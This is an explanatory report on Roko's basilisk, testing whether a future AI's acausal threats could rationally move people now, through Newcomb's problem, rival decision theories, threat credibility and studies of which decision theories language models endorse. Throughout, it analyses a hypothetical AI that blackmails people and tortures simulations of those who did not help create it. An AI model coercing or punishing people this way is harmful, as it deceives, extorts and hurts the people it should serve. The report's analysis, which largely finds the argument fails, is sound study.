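# Whether threats from a hypothetical future AI can rationally motivate present action

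## What is the argument that a future AI could threaten us now?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a very powerful future artificial intelligence (AI) punishes people who knew it might come about and did not do all they could to help create it. According to the argument, a person who foresees this has a reason to start helping now. A user called Roko posted the idea on the online forum LessWrong in July 2010. It is the best-known of a small group of arguments that hypothetical future machines could influence people alive today.

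All of these arguments depend on a threat, meaning a plan to harm someone unless they do something, made in order to get them to do it. The action the threatener wants is the demand, and carrying out the harm after a refusal is follow-through. A kidnapper's ransom note is a familiar example. Unlike a kidnapper, Roko's AI cannot send its targets a message, because it does not exist until after they have made their choice. If the threat works at all, it works because the targets figure out for themselves what the AI would do. This is usually called an acausal threat, since no chain of causes runs from the threatener to the target.

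The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT" gave the word a newer meaning, information that harms whoever perceives it. According to LessWrong's wiki, Roko's post got the name because merely hearing its argument would supposedly put the hearer at risk of punishment.

### What Roko argued

The AI in the post is benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed a goal for a safe superintelligent AI that he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would pursue what humanity wants, in a way that leaves room for moral progress. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which was behind the forum, hoped to create such an AI, and some donors gave heavily to the cause. Roko asked what an AI with that goal would do about the people who had held back their support.

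The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, reprints the core of Roko's post and explains the reasoning. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could save many of them, so more people die the longer it takes to arrive. Donations would make it arrive sooner, and the prospect of punishment would bring in donations. An AI that adds up benefits and harms across everybody might therefore accept the suffering of some ungenerous donors in order to arrive sooner. Roko wrote that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (dangers to the survival of humanity) and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to the cause. To precommit is to commit in advance to a later choice.

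Even if the donor had died, the AI could punish a simulation of them, on the assumption that people ought to care about a faithful copy of themselves as they care about themselves. Roko also thought that people who had considered this possibility were likelier targets, because they had a better chance of modelling the AI's reasoning. Everyone who had ignored the problem would enjoy fun and plenty, while perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help would endure a living hell. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but he thought utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone, tends to permit exactly this kind of injustice.

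Roko suggested a cheap way for donors to escape the threat. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give all the winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some branch of the universe contains a version of the buyer who wins and donates the money, and Roko thought this would be enough. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

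Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons in this utilitarian way about humanity's extrapolated wishes, because a machine meant to serve human values would end up violating them. He was not raising money for the AI, though retellings often get this wrong. In the comments he asked for a different goal, one that "can't use negative incentives" on the people trying to reduce the risks. It was consistent for him to treat the threat as a reason to oppose the AI, because believing that an AI would torture its lukewarm supporters does not by itself determine whether to support it more or try to ensure that it never exists.

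Yudkowsky deleted the post and the discussion under it within four hours and banned the topic from the forum for more than five years, which made the post famous. He later explained that he thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but feared that some repaired version might do harm and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

Most commenters on LessWrong had rejected the argument when it appeared. Outside the forum, people took the deletion as a sign that its members believed it, and LessWrong's wiki says RationalWiki's editors mistook the argument, which was an attack on Yudkowsky's plans, for promotion of them. The RationalWiki article maintains that some members do take the argument seriously. It also says that although neither Yudkowsky nor the forum endorses the basilisk, they endorse almost all of the premises that lead to it. If that is even partly right, rejecting the conclusion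 is not enough, and someone has to identify the false premise. The same article denies that the idea was Roko's own. By its account, people at the Singularity Institute were already discussing something similar by July 2010, and Stuart Armstrong had introduced "acausal blackmail" in a LessWrong post that March, as an implication of a decision theory Yudkowsky had devised.

### Newcomb's problem

The idea that a machine could gain by punishing people for their past choices comes from a long-running dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to the puzzle that is normally used to explain this dispute.

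*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version of Newcomb's problem. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already guessed what the agent will do. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty. She has since gone away. Should the agent take both boxes or only box B?

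There is a good argument for each answer. People who take only box B get $1,000,000 99% of the time, an average of $990,000, while people who take both boxes average $11,000. That seems to favour taking only box B. But nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more whether the million is there ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or not ($1,000 instead of nothing).

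The puzzle does not require a near-perfect predictor. With these prizes, taking one box wins more money on average if her accuracy is above 50.05%.

Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer it is, and many think the other half are being silly. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, which quotes him, also reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one.

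### Three families of decision theory

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Its adherents take both boxes, because taking box A adds $1,000 and cannot change what the predictor did. The same reasoning leads to a worse outcome in another case, where two psychological twins, who reason in exactly the same way, sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin defects for the same reason, so each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would have received by cooperating.

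Evidential decision theory tells the agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Its adherents take one box, since learning that one had done so would be excellent news about the contents. The theory looks worse in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. There, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is pleasant and does no damage in itself. On the standard form of the theory one should still abstain, because lighting up would be bad news about whether one has the lesion. Most people find this silly, as abstaining does nothing to remove the lesion. (Some defenders of the theory have refined it to avoid this advice, and the refined versions take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

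Under a logical decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. The main versions are Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, yet it makes no sense to imagine one working calculator giving a different sum while the other stays the same. The twins are like the calculators, so an agent who follows a logical theory cooperates, on the ground that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. She also takes one box, because an accurate predictor carries something like a copy of her reasoning. But she smokes, because a lesion does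 not predict anything.

The recommendations line up like this:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twins | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Evidential (standard form) | One box | Cooperate | Abstain |
| Logical (functional) | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares present the bottom row as the best of both worlds, but they are arguing for their own theory. The standard reply from causal decision theorists is that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational, so no theory should get credit for collecting the money.

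Roko's argument is Newcomb's problem with the AI as the chooser. LessWrong's wiki article describes an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob will do things that Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she has not. Alice is the predictor, because she has read Bob's source code, and she is certain that he will exist one day. The money she leaves him is the million in the opaque box. If she leaves nothing, punishing her takes effort and cannot change what she did, so skipping the punishment is like taking the extra $1,000.

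If Bob follows causal decision theory, he will not punish anyone when the time comes. Alice can see this in his code, so she leaves him nothing. If he follows a logical decision theory, he may treat Alice's accurate model of him and his own later choice as two runs of the same procedure. If that procedure punishes refusal, Alice will see this when she runs it in her head, and Bob will get his money. A machine cannot sign an agreement before it exists, so "precommitted" in Roko's post has to mean that the AI's decision theory would lead it to punish. It is a separate question whether any logical theory really recommends this, and Yudkowsky denies that any human is in Alice's position.

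### The argument as six premises

Without the details of 2010 (the donors, the lottery ticket, the utilitarian AI) the argument has a general form:

1. An AI with the power to punish people who are alive today may come to exist.
2. It would follow through on a threat against those who had refused its demand.
3. The threat can reach people now, although the AI has no way to send it.
4. The threat demands a known action, so that people can tell what would count as complying.
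5. The expected harm from refusing exceeds the cost of complying.
6. Complying is the rational response to such a threat.

If all six premises hold, people who understand the argument should do now what the AI would want. Each premise can fail independently, and the argument fails if any one of them does, so this report tests each one separately below.

The premises also differ in kind. The first three concern what a machine might do and what people can know about it, so they are matters of degree. A person can think follow-through unlikely without ruling it out. The fourth is also partly a matter of degree, but if people have no more reason to expect punishment for idleness than for helping, even a real danger of punishment doesn't help them decide what to do. The sixth is a claim about rationality, which forecasting cannot settle.

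### The arithmetic

Premise 5 is a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance of being punished for not complying, *H* the size of the harm, and *c* the cost of complying, with *H* and *c* in the same units of whatever the person cares about. Then the premise says:

comply if *p* × *H* > *c*

Suppose *p* is one in a million, *H* is 1,000,000,000 and *c* is 10. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, or 1,000. That is a hundred times the loss from complying, so complying is rational under the inequality, even though the punishment will almost certainly never happen.

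A probability of one in a million can come from ordinary doubts. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the AI ever exists, one in a hundred that it would then carry out its threat, and one in a hundred that it would then punish this particular person for this particular refusal. Multiplying the three gives one in a million. Since *p* already includes these doubts about the earlier premises, someone who finds all of them far-fetched may still get a number that favours compliance.

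Moderate doubt does little to weaken the argument. If the threat is ten times less likely, the expected harm is 100, still ten times the cost. The cost exceeds the expected harm only if *p* is below one in a hundred million. An objection must therefore show either that the probability is far lower than assumed or that multiplying a tiny chance by a vast harm is the wrong way to decide. Because the argument relies on a vast harm to outweigh a tiny probability, people compare the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes it prudent to believe.

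Roko himself assumed a much higher probability and a much higher cost. In a later comment, preserved in the *Roko's basilisk* article, he said he regretted ever coming across these ideas and put the small probability he had in mind at about 1 in 500, which is 2,000 times the invented figure. The AI in his post required all of a donor's disposable income, and the lottery ticket was attractive because it seemed to reduce *c* to the price of a ticket.

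The inequality leaves out two things. First, complying may bring its own danger, for instance from some other being that punishes people who comply. Second, the threat can depend on how the person would respond, because a threatener chooses targets partly by how likely they are to give in. A government that never pays ransoms may lose badly in a given kidnapping but still benefit from the policy, because kidnappers learn to go elsewhere. A person could therefore accept every number above and still have grounds to refuse, which is why premise 6 is separate from premise 5.

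### Being moved and having a reason

A threat can influence someone without giving them a good reason to act. For example, a traveller might cancel her flight because she dreamed of a crash, even though the dream gives her no information about the aeroplane. People can also have a good reason to act and ignore it, as when a smoker who knows what cigarettes do lights another one. The six premises bear on whether a future AI's threats should change anyone's behaviour, while whether they ever do is a question for psychology.

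Roko's post conflated whether people fear the punishment with whether that fear is well founded. He expected readers to object that nobody could take the possibility of punishment seriously enough to be motivated by it, and he answered that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to stay anonymous, had worried about it so much that they had terrible nightmares. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but it isn't evidence that the person's fear was well founded, because people's fears are not a good guide to what a superintelligence would do with its resources.

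Whether people would give in to the threat bears on premise 2, because it affects whether the AI would have any motive to follow through. An AI that wants donations gains from a policy of punishment only if the prospect of punishment gets people to donate, however good or bad the philosophical case for giving in may be. The AI would therefore have to take into account how people would respond. Whether people ought to give in is a separate question, and a reader's fear does not show that she ought to comply.

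## Would the AI have a reason to carry out the threat?

Suppose the AI exists, and someone who foresaw it did nothing to help. The AI can use computing power to torment a copy of that person or to do something it wants. Neither choice changes how much help it received. According to LessWrong's wiki, commenters raised this objection in 2010, and Yudkowsky later called it the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. A superintelligence might need very little computing power to torment people, but if punishment gains it nothing, it still does better to use that power for something else.

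### Solving the game backwards

The objection is easier to see with invented numbers. A person chooses whether to help the AI, and the AI then chooses whether to punish a refusal. Helping lowers the person's payoff by 10 and raises the AI's by 100. Punishment lowers the person's payoff by 1,000 and the AI's by 1.

| What happens | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −10 | 100 |
| She refuses, and the AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |
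| She refuses, and the AI punishes her | −1,000 | −1 |

Game theorists solve a game like this from the last move back, a method called backward induction. If the person has refused, the AI gets −1 by punishing her and 0 by leaving her alone, so it leaves her alone. She can work this out beforehand, so she refuses, because she would lose 10 by helping and loses nothing by refusing.

Another pair of plans looks stable. The AI plans to punish any refusal, the person helps, and the AI never has to act on its plan. Neither could do better by changing only its own plan, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But if the person did refuse, the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy in 1960, thought that threats of this kind should not move anybody. Kamiński (2017) remarks that Schelling's idea of an "incredible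 threat" was intuitive but hard to formalise. Reinhard Selten found a way to do so in 1965, according to Econlib's biography of him. The AI's plan fails his condition, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach.

Schelling also explained how a threatener can get around this problem by removing his own freedom to back down. A government might hand its missiles to a machine that launches them automatically after an attack. But the threatener has to bind himself before the target decides, and Roko's AI does not exist at that point. Anyone who thinks the AI would follow through therefore has to identify some other reason for it to do so.

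### Reputation

People often carry out a threat after it has failed to influence others who are watching. A shop might spend far more on prosecuting a thief than the stolen goods were worth, to discourage other thieves. Could an AI punish people for the same reason?

Selten examined this kind of motive in a story about a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the competitor comes in, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war and earn 0. Sharing in every town earns 40 in total. If the chain fights the first three entrants and this scares off the other 17, it earns 85. It would still earn more than 40 if it had to fight 11 price wars, since the nine remaining towns would bring in 45.

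Backward induction gives a different answer. In the 20th town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. Everybody knows this, so a price war in the 19th town cannot influence the 20th competitor, and the chain shares there too. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, follows the same reasoning back to the first town, where the chain also shares the market.

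Few people would expect a real chain store to behave like this. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and thought that explaining human behaviour would take a theory of limited rationality. Trockel (1986) saw the credibility of threats as the crucial point in the debate that followed. Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) showed that a little uncertainty is enough to restore deterrence. If the competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, a chain that doesn't enjoy them still has a reason to fight early on, to keep the competitors unsure whether it does.

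Reputation can make follow-through rational, but only when there are others left to threaten. The AI in Roko's post is a single dominant superintelligence, and it is hard to see whom it would need to impress. A weaker AI, with rivals to scare or humans to control, might well want to look ruthless. Even then, people who failed to donate before it existed would be strange targets, because it will never again need help coming into existence. If it wants obedience now, it can punish somebody who disobeys it now, and onlookers would learn much more from that about what will happen to them. It would also have to punish in public, because tormenting a simulation that nobody else knows about would not affect its reputation.

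### Threats that were rational to make

Some philosophers have argued that a threat can be worth carrying out because it was worth making. The argument comes from the Cold War. A state that sincerely intends to retaliate against a nuclear attack may prevent the attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills millions of people and saves nobody. The philosopher Gregory Kavka was struck that a state could have excellent reasons to intend to retaliate but no reason to do it.

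Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 shows, outside nuclear deterrence, the gap between having a reason to intend an act and having a reason to do it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours earlier. Kavka thought that a rational person could not win the money. She knows at midnight that she will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, and people cannot intend to do what they know they will not do.

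David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka. He held that if forming the intention makes your life go better, it is rational both to form it and to act on it. Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and the illness is worth -10. Someone who reasons like Gauthier ends up with 90, compared with 0 for someone who reasons like Kavka. Gauthier applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence and defended carrying out a threat that was rational to make.

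The usual reply to Gauthier is that he has shown that it pays to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin, but not that drinking it is a good idea once the money is in the bank. His argument has a more specific problem when applied to threats. The person who drinks the toxin has her million, so intending to drink and then drinking leave her better off than if she had never considered the offer. A threatener whose threat has failed did not get what he wanted, and punishing the target makes him worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier accepted this difference in the 1990s and stopped defending the execution of failed threats. The same problem applies to Roko's AI, because everyone it would punish is someone on whom the threat failed.

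Timing is also a problem for the AI. In Kavka's puzzle, you are there at midnight to form the intention. The AI comes into existence only after the donors have decided, so it has no earlier promise or threat of its own to keep. To get round this, one has to treat the AI's way of making decisions as though it had been operating before the AI existed.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Logical decision theories offer a way to do that. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains one of their main ideas with a case in which an AI is blackmailed. The AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The AI can stop the virus by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI would pay.

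Under causal decision theory, an AI that finds the virus already released pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein would rather have the AI choose a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation it might observe. A policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing because the researcher then never releases the virus. An AI that selects policies therefore chooses to refuse, and would still refuse if it saw the virus running.

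The same method could lead an AI to blackmail people. In the table above, once the person has refused, punishing her is worth −1 to the AI and sparing her is worth 0. But if she can predict the AI's behavior, a policy of punishing refusals gets it her help, worth 100, while a policy of sparing people gets it nothing. An AI that selects policies might therefore punish a refusal even though doing so leaves it worse off by that stage.

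An AI could take one box in Newcomb's problem and still not carry out the threat. An evidential decision theorist takes one box because doing so is evidence that box B, which she can't see into, contains the money. But the AI can look up who helped it. If it already knows that someone gave nothing, punishing that person provides no further evidence about the donation, so an AI that follows evidential decision theory has no reason to punish. To have a reason, the AI must keep following the policy that would have been best before it learned the facts, as it would under updateless or functional decision theory.

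Punishing must also be the AI's best policy. Suppose 1,000 people could help, each helper gives the AI 100 units of value, and each punishment uses up 1. If the policy persuades ten people, the AI gains 1,000 units and uses 990 to punish the others, so it comes out slightly ahead. If the policy persuades only nine, the AI gains 900 and uses 991. The small amount each punishment uses does matter here, because very few people need to respond for the policy to be worthwhile. People who still worry about the basilisk suggest that the AI could use even less by punishing only a random few of those who refused, although this also reduces the expected harm to each of them.

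The AI gains from carrying out the threat only if the ten people are responding to what it would really do. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the punishment while it avoided using resources to carry it out. If a bluffing AI would frighten them just as much, actual punishment recruits nobody extra, and a logical decision theorist has no more reason to punish than a causal one. Whether the targets can tell a real threat from a bluff depends on how much they can know about the AI. It gains nothing from punishing people who would refuse whatever its policy was.

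How much the AI loses by punishing people also depends on what it cares about. An AI that is indifferent to people loses only the computing power. The benevolent AI in Roko's post would also count the victims' suffering, which makes punishment a much greater loss for it. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI pursuing humanity's extrapolated wishes would never torture anyone for this purpose, because torture and blackmail violate ordinary human values. Even by Roko's utilitarian reasoning, the policy has to attract a lot of help to outweigh the suffering, so the bluffing problem is more serious for his AI than for a callous one.

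### Would a capable AI come to honour such policies?

An AI that starts with causal decision theory might not keep it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine such an AI that will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself (the psychological twins' game). Before the copying, the AI can see that rewriting itself to cooperate will cause both versions to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. If it gets the chance only after the copying, it treats the other version's choice as independent of its own, so it has no reason to change.

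A causal AI that can modify itself therefore binds itself to do well in Newcomb-like situations that begin after the modification, but it still does badly in those that began earlier.

Soares and Fallenstein show how odd this is with a problem they call retro-blackmail. The researcher, the virus and the sums are as before, but he now bases his prediction on a stolen copy of the AI's original code. After the theft and before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. An AI that would do this fares well, because the researcher would see that in the stolen code and not blackmail the AI.

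The causal AI declines to become a refuser, because it regards the stolen copy as separate and beyond its influence. If the copy would choose to become a refuser, the researcher will not attack, and the AI gains nothing by changing. If the copy would not, the researcher will attack, and the AI would rather be able to pay $100 million than be bound to refuse and lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification that would have protected it.

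People who heard of the basilisk in 2010 are in the researcher's position because they formed their idea of the AI before it existed. To a causal AI, that idea is as fixed as the stolen code. Such an AI might well commit itself to carrying out threats against people who have not yet decided what to do, but it would have no reason to include people who decided before it was switched on. Becoming more intelligent would not change that, since the AI is already calculating correctly by its own standards.

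People who take the basilisk seriously have replied that this objection considers only one universe and one direction of time. They argue that an AI might want to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, and that a policy of punishment could serve that goal if similar AIs in all those worlds reason alike. The AI might also learn a logical decision theory before it becomes superintelligent, and then have no reason to abandon it.

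The first part of the reply assumes what it needs to prove. An AI that uses causal decision theory could want to exist in many worlds and still see that tormenting somebody in this one does not cause it to exist in another. It would find the policy attractive only if it already used a logical decision theory. Learning about a theory also does not require adopting it, since a philosopher can teach Kant without becoming a Kantian. The second part is harder to dismiss, because nothing guarantees that an AI will begin with causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein want designers to avoid that theory because it leaves an AI open to extortion, although they had no complete formal theory to replace it. Whether an AI would honour policies about the past therefore depends largely on the decision theory it starts with.

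### Which decision theories current AI systems favour

Researchers can put some of these questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) found the same result with seven newer models from seven companies. Six of them also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six chose to smoke. Functional decision theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

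The author then cut the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking both boxes now yields about $1,010 on average, compared with $991 for taking only box B, so an evidential or functional decision theorist should switch to taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched, one model would not answer, and the other four still took one box. Grok was one of those four, although it had calculated roughly the same averages as DeepSeek. The other three may have assumed a nearly perfect predictor, since taking one box still yields more if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Any of the four may also have been repeating a familiar answer to a famous puzzle. The author calls the test an exploration and notes that the wording of the prompts may have influenced the results.

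Larger tests give similar results. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 Newcomb-like problems. Of the 5,760 responses, an average of 84.07% supported evidential over causal decision theory. The models scored 93.8% on questions about evidential theory but only 48.7% on those about causal theory, so part of the preference may come from a poor grasp of causal theory. Even an AI that follows evidential theory has no reason to punish people it already knows refused.

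*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked for the correct decision theory. We therefore cannot safely assume that advanced AIs will be causal decision theorists, who would not punish people to influence choices already made. But naming a theory is very different from acting on it when that requires a sacrifice, and a functional decision theorist would still have to conclude that punishment was the best policy before carrying out the threat.

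The main experiment in the same post shows how training might push an AI the other way. It trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The training scored each of Kimi's answers by how well it did against the other answers in its group, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.8 on average, a defector scores 1.8, and the group's average is 0.9. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though every answer scores 0 once they all defect.

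After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one. It was also tested on DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers and another 130 measure a model's attitudes. On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers switched from evidential to causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. Kimi still got just under 90% of the other questions right, compared with 40% for guessing, so the training had not simply made its answers unreliable.

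The experiment used a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and it is not known how large the effect would be in the training of commercial models. But there is a more general argument for expecting it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an AI which cares only about its reward in the current training episode will probably end up with causal decision theory. If it gave up some of that reward to cooperate with itself in other episodes, training would remove that behaviour. Such an AI would be a poor candidate for the basilisk, because punishing people for the past also means giving something up now for no later effect.

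### An AI that people design to punish

An AI that values punishment for its own sake would have a reason to carry out the threat without any unusual decision theory. If the AI's −1 payoff in the table were 5, backward induction would predict that it will punish a refusal and that the person will help. It is unclear, though, why anyone would build such an AI.

Builders who only want support for their project are in much the same position as the AI. By the time they finish, they have received all the help they will get. Giving the machine a desire for revenge at that point gains them nothing and makes it more dangerous, possibly to them. They could instead announce the plan while they still need help, and build the desire into the first version so that nobody could remove it later. This would solve the credibility problem in the way Schelling described. It would also be an ordinary threat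 by people who exist now, and governments and rival developers would have an obvious reason to stop them.

Fear could in principle lead people to build a vengeful AI that they don't want. If I expect others to succeed in building one, I may want to be on record as having helped. In a bank run, each depositor likewise withdraws her money because she expects the others to. But depositors all know which bank to run to, and withdrawing gets each of them her money back. The frightened builders would have to settle on one particular kind of AI that almost none of them wants, when they would all be safer if nobody built it. Anyone frightened enough to act could also work against the project, and people have no reason to join unless they expect it to succeed.

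That leaves people who like the idea of punishing those who refused, out of cruelty or because they think the punishment is deserved. There have been enough murderous cults and dictators that one can't rule them out. But they would choose victims according to their own grudges, and would more likely target political enemies or a hated minority than people who gave too little money to AI research.

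## Can a threat reach people who cannot observe the AI?

A family that gets a ransom note can check whether the threat is real. They can ask for a photograph of their son holding today's newspaper, and the police may know whether this gang has killed anyone before. A person who worries about Roko's AI has nobody to ask, and she even has to guess what the AI wants from her.

An AI that chooses its policy gains from punishing people only if their expectations depend on what it would really do. Anyone can imagine a machine that tortures people, so imagining one does not establish this dependence. For the threat to work, there must be some way for a person's thoughts today to depend on the choice of a machine that does not exist yet.

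### Alice and Bob

In the story of Alice and Bob from LessWrong's wiki, Alice reads Bob's source code before anyone runs him. She finds that he will treat her badly unless she leaves him money, so she leaves it. Bob has influenced her before he exists, but nothing has travelled back in time, because Alice's forecast and Bob's later behaviour both follow from code that was already written. If the code had made Bob leave everyone alone, Alice would have discovered that and kept her money.

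In the blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, it is the blackmailer who predicts what his target will do, as the researcher with the virus did. The target gets a letter, which she can read without knowing anything about how he thinks. Alice gets no letter, so the threat reaches her only through what she knows about Bob.

The story assumes that Alice has Bob's exact code, that she is certain he will exist, and that her choice and his are linked. Real people don't fully meet any of these conditions, but it matters a lot which one fails.

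Doubt about whether Bob will exist weakens the threat but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose, as before, that Alice loses 10 by helping and 1,000 if she is punished. If she thinks Bob has a 50% chance of existing, she loses 500 on average by refusing, and she should still help unless his chance is below 1%. Her doubt doesn't remove Bob's motive either, because he already exists by the time he decides anything.

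Errors in the code can do more damage. Suppose Alice has an early draft of Bob's code, and the programmers later rewrite the part that deals with punishment. Her forecast is based on the draft, so it would be the same whatever the final version of Bob decides, and he gains nothing from punishing her. If the programmers had rewritten only the part that plays chess, Alice could have used the draft just as well as the final version. She therefore doesn't need most of Bob's code, but she does need the part that determines whether he punishes, and she has to know which part that is.

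The link can also fail because of how Alice decides. If she would refuse whatever the code contained, or would leave Bob the money because she likes him, even a perfect forecast would not change what he receives.

People today can't inspect the AI's code because nobody has written it. Even if they had the code, it might not help them much. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that full transparency is rare in the real world, and that an AI given another AI's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) may have to process an input at least as large as itself.

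### How much correlation is enough?

In theory, Alice does not need the exact code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces it with a single number. Two players each submit a rule for playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Before acting, each rule receives a noisy measure of how different the two rules are. In one example, each player picks a threshold, and their rule cooperates if the measured difference is at or below that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1.

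If both players choose a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds 1 and they always cooperate. Suppose one of them cheats a little by lowering his threshold to 0.9. He now defects 20% of the time, but the gap between the thresholds makes the other player defect 10% of the time. Cheating therefore lowers his average from 3 to 2.9.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between players more directly, as the probability *b* that if one player changes strategy, the other changes in the same way. Independent players have a *b* of 0 and exact copies have a *b* of 1. The psychological twins, for example, each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate. A twin who switches to defecting gets $1,000 with probability *b* and $1,001,000 otherwise, so switching stops being worthwhile once *b* is above 0.001. The threshold is this low because a twin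 who defects can gain only $1,000 but could lose $999,000.

These results support the basilisk argument because they suggest that a very weak link might be enough, but there must be some link. If the measure of difference gives the same number whatever rules the players choose, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. The players also need a credible source for the measure, such as a mediator who compares their rules, or the knowledge that both rules came from the same code base. But nobody can compare a person's idea of a future AI with the AI itself.

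### Why a bluffing AI does better

Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that no human has a link of this kind with a future AI. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, quotes him and still finds this a fairly good explanation. Raemon wrote the post because about once a month LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user frightened of acausal threats.

Yudkowsky began with the prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by defecting against someone who cooperates in the belief that the player will too, so cooperating safely requires very strong knowledge of the other player. In Roko's scenario, the AI defects by not torturing anybody. To give the AI a reason to punish, a person would have to know it well enough to recognise a bluff, and help only if it wasn't bluffing.

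Yudkowsky thought that "literally nobody on Earth, including me," knew enough to do this even on purpose. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might manage it. He couldn't see why a human would work that hard to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt her.

Suppose again that 1,000 people could help, that each helper is worth 100 units to the AI, and that each punishment uses up 1 unit. Fifty of them are frightened enough to help.

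| The AI's policy | Helpers | Value of help | Used on punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Punish, and nobody can tell the difference | 50 | 5,000 | 950 | 4,050 |
| Punish, and ten more people help because of it | 60 | 6,000 | 940 | 5,060 |

To be worthwhile, punishment must still gain the AI at least ten helpers, but they must now be people who would have refused to help an AI that was bluffing. The 50 frightened people don't count towards the ten, because they would help a bluffing AI too.

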